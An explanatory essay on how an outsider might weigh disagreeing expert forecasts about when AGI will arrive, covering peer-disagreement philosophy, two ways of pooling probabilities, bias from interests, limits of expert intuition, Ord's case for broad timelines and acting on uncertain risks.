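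Many researchers once dismissed forecasts of near-term AGI as absurd. Their reaction would be better evidence against those forecasts if sceptics had been right in every past dispute about AI. Optimists have had to admit that they were wrong about self-driving cars, but sceptics have also had to admit that AI can do many things they thought it couldn't.

Elga doesn't think his rule forces everyone to give up their views on controversial subjects. Two friends who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions, so neither counts the other as a peer on abortion. In the dispute over AGI, Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about what benchmark scores show and how soon gains from better software will run out, so each may similarly have grounds to favour his own forecast.

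This answer makes it easy for two camps to ignore each other. It's also of little use to an outsider who has no settled view on the related questions. Such a person has no good reason to favour either man at first, and might start with the average of their figures, about 35%.

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), objects that Elga's rule lets opinions override the evidence. If one peer gives a hypothesis 70% and another gives it 30%, the rule yields 50%, regardless of the evidence. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom mistakenly reject it. She should become less certain, since so many competent people think she has made a mistake, but she should still count the proof as very strong evidence. Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, answers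 Kelly and thinks something close to equal weight must be right.

Nobody has anything like a proof about when AGI will arrive, so the two rules differ less here than in Kelly's example. Kelly's point is still useful to outsiders, who may consider facts as well as opinions as long as they don't count the same facts twice. METR published its assessment of Anthropic after the LEAP panel answered in the spring, so a reader can reasonably use the assessment to adjust the panel's dates.

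### Two ways to combine the same opinions

If 70% of experts give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by some year and the other 30% give it a 50% chance, the plain average is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%.

Another common method takes a weighted geometric mean of the odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. The weighted mean is (1/19)^0.7 × 1^0.3, or odds of about 0.127, which is a probability of about 11%. Two analysts could report 18.5% and 11% from the same answers.

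The plain average makes sense when the experts disagree about how the world works and only one side can be right. If an outsider thinks the majority has a 70% chance of being right about that and the minority 30%, the laws of probability give 18.5%. The weights have to be the outsider's own probabilities that each side is right, and the size of each camp is only a rough guide to them.

Geometric pooling makes more sense when the experts are all reading the same evidence and differ mostly because of random error. If one expert overstates the odds by a factor of three and another understates them by a factor of three, the geometric mean cancels the errors exactly. The method is also convenient because, if all the experts later learn the same fact and revise their odds by the same factor, an analyst gets the same result by pooling before or after the revision.

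The geometric method's weakness is its sensitivity to very low answers. If the majority in the example had answered 0.1% instead of 5%, the geometric result would fall from 11% to 0.8%, while the plain average would fall only to 15.1%. A single answer of zero makes the result zero. This is a serious problem in surveys, because many respondents have never thought about the difference between one in 20 and one in 1,000.

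Neither rule works well when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 10%. One then studies an unreleased model and the other studies the supply of chips, and each moves to 25%. Both rules give 25%. But each discovery tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, so someone who learned of both should multiply the original odds by nine to get 50%.

For AGI, the plain average seems the better starting point, because the main disagreements are about how the world works, such as whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration long enough to reach AGI. An outsider who uses the average should also adjust the weights as evidence comes in. If the year in the example passes without AGI, the minority's weight should drop from 30% to about 18%, because the minority gave that outcome a 50% chance and the majority gave it 95%.

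### Reasons to discount each side

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports paid for by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, because an interest can also affect what people study and how they interpret a doubtful result.

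The heads of AI companies have an interest in making AGI sound close, because they need investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing power. Their employees are also self-selected, because people who think AGI is centuries away seldom take a job building it. But 80,000 Hours argues against ignoring company leaders altogether, because they know the most about the next generation of models.

A made-up example shows how much weight a prediction of AGI within ten years might deserve, depending on who makes it. Suppose an outsider starts by giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving in that time. A company head with an interest in AGI would predict it 95% of the time if it is coming and 85% of the time if it isn't, so his prediction should raise the outsider's estimate only to 11%. A professor with nothing to gain would predict it 60% of the time if it is coming and 15% of the time if it isn't,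 so her prediction should raise the estimate from 10% to 31%. The company head's interest makes his prediction very weak evidence that AGI is near, but sceptics are mistaken if they treat company hype as evidence that AGI is far away.

People outside the companies have interests too. LeCun's company will do better if language models disappoint. Safety organisations find it easier to raise money if the danger seems close, and researchers who spent decades on other methods might prefer to believe those methods are still needed.

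Academics' main handicap is that they can study a model only after its release, when its makers may already be testing a better one. This is a reason to discount academics' forecasts for the next year or two. It matters less for forecasts about 2045, since nobody has seen the models that will exist then.

Researchers once risked ridicule for talking about AGI, which could also have biased academic opinion towards later dates. Michael and colleagues found little sign in 2022 that language researchers were still hiding their views on AGI, so fear of ridicule probably has little effect on more recent surveys. The effect of self-selection may have lasted longer. Someone who wanted to build AGI in 2010 had good reason to leave for DeepMind, and the colleagues who stayed at universities and later became senior professors may have been more doubtful. If so, self-selection has biased opinion towards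 earlier dates at AI companies and later dates at universities.

Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because a layperson who seeks a second opinion within the field will hear the same bias again. A partial remedy is to look for people who have moved toward the other side's view. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that between 2023 and early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his forecast later and Erdil moved his earlier. Both changes were inconvenient for the men who made them, which suggests that they were paying attention to the evidence.

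### Whether knowing AI helps people forecast it

Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying the skilled intuition of firefighters and nurses. They tried to work out why they had such different opinions of experts and ended up largely agreeing. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a proper chance to learn its patterns.

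An experienced nurse may sense that a baby is seriously ill before she can explain why, because there are real early signs and she has seen many sick babies and learned what happened to them. A stock trader also has plenty of practice, but any reliable public sign that a share will rise is already reflected in its price. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than newspaper readers did. An expert's confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is right, because false intuitions feel the same as true ones.

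AI researchers meet both conditions for some of their judgements. They run many experiments and often learn within days whether an idea worked, so a researcher's hunch that a training method will fail deserves respect. Her hunch that AGI will arrive in 2047 meets neither condition. The history of technology may not be regular enough to predict over decades, and she has no earlier case of AGI to learn from.

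80,000 Hours similarly argues that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field or giving accurate probabilities. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, however, and some AGI forecasts come from explicit models whose assumptions outsiders can examine. These models are easier to criticise than intuitions, but their most important inputs, such as how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers, are often intuitive guesses.

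Moti Mizrahi is much more pessimistic about experts. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. This seems too strong for AI, where domain experts did better than superforecasters on all four capability questions scored so far from the 2022 tournament. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a more moderate consensus that such expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

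An outsider can learn more by asking each group of experts only about the part of the problem it knows. Majority agreement on when AGI will arrive is weaker evidence, because every group in the majority is partly guessing about matters outside its own work.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is a broad timeline, which spreads the probability of AGI arriving over many years. He thinks most people should stop asking whether short or long timelines are correct.

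Ord's first argument resembles Elga's. Very intelligent and well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world, and they draw on insights from different fields that no single person can fully judge. Anyone who names a narrow range of years has to think it very unlikely that these people see something he has missed. Ord points out that among true peers, the other person sees more clearly half the time.

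The second argument is that many of the experts have broad timelines themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance only by some time after 2050. Ord translates these figures into a 28% chance in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A politician who heard only "2030" would probably imagine a range of a few years.

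Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 is a decent approach. The mixture is a plain average of their curves, so it is wider than most of the individual forecasts. This is reasonable for someone who can't tell which of them is right, but the width partly reflects that person's ignorance and should shrink as evidence comes in.

Two people with broad timelines would still disagree about most policies if one had a median of 2032 and the other a median of 2060. Ord's argument works best against people who are sure of a date, including those who are sure that AGI will not arrive within ten years.

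Ord wants governments and universities to put more effort into preparing for an early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least ready. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected slower projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Since Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

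Plans also need to suit the world in which AI arrives, so a plan that depends on the details of 2026 relies on AI arriving soon. In 2028 the United States will probably have the same president and leading AI companies as it does now. By 2035 the leading companies may be different, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed how voters feel about AI.

### Acting on a view that is probably wrong

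People can disagree about what to believe and still agree about what to do. People buy fire insurance, for example, even when they think a fire is very unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats disagreement about belief and disagreement about action separately.

The same reasoning can justify preparing for AGI even if only a minority of experts expect it soon. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the minority is right and AGI will arrive within ten years. If it arrived with no preparation, a country would lose $1 trillion through disruption and accidents. A preparation programme would prevent a fifth of that loss. The programme's expected benefit is 10% of $200 billion, or $20 billion, so it would be worth buying for $5 billion even though AGI probably won't arrive within the ten years.

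At that price the programme is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 2.5%, so the country does not have to choose between the 18.5% and 11% estimates pooled from the same opinions. The choice would matter if the programme cost $30 billion, because the expected benefit is $37 billion at 18.5% and about $23 billion at 11%. A general halt to AI development could cost far more than $30 billion, and would be justified only if AGI were more likely or the loss prevented were much greater.

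80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% consider safe. No sensible passenger would board just because the experts disagree. The comparison is persuasive partly because a passenger who refuses to fly loses only a day and takes another plane, whereas giving up AI could mean giving up new medicines and much else. It therefore supports investigating the risks of AI more strongly than it supports giving up AI altogether.

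Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which events should change the plan. They would revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI could complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic suggests the second event may not be far off, although leading research and automating it are different measures. Sarma and colleagues would base policies for workers on observed effects on jobs, and security measures on what AI can do. Ord adds that waiting for certainty is itself a choice, because only hasty and blunt responses will be left by the time it comes.

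### Why this does not give every alarming minority a claim

One objection is that this arithmetic is too easy to exploit. If a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion justifies spending billions, so does a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million times as much. A small group that wants attention only has to describe a bigger catastrophe, and governments can't prepare for every catastrophe that an expert fears.

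The best protection is to examine the probability before multiplying it by anything. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing even more energetic collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without any such result. This reply directly addressed the critics' fear and left the probability of such a disaster close to zero.

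Nobody has produced a comparable answer to the case for near-term AGI, and Williams, a sceptic himself, knows of none. Many who think AGI will probably take longer, including Erdil, still give an early arrival a substantial chance. Critics of the collider had no such support from the physicists who disagreed with them.

A minority also earns attention by making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The AI Futures Project has published dated forecasts, graded them, and moved its dates both earlier and later. A group that explained away every failure, or said only that disaster might come some day, would deserve much less attention. By the same standard, if AI progress slowed for several years and the effects of AI on research faded, people who expect AGI soon should lose influence.

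Finally, the proposed action has to be better than the alternatives, even after counting the other dangers people warn about. Some people warn that slowing AI down would delay cures for fatal diseases or let an authoritarian country take the lead, and those risks should be weighed in the same way. Training government staff to test AI systems, or planning what to do if AI research suddenly speeds up, helps under most of these views and does little damage if AGI is fifty years away. A long halt would help greatly if some of the safety researchers are right, but do great harm if some of their opponents are. A 10% chance that a warning is correct can therefore be enough to justify training and planning without being enough to justify a long halt.
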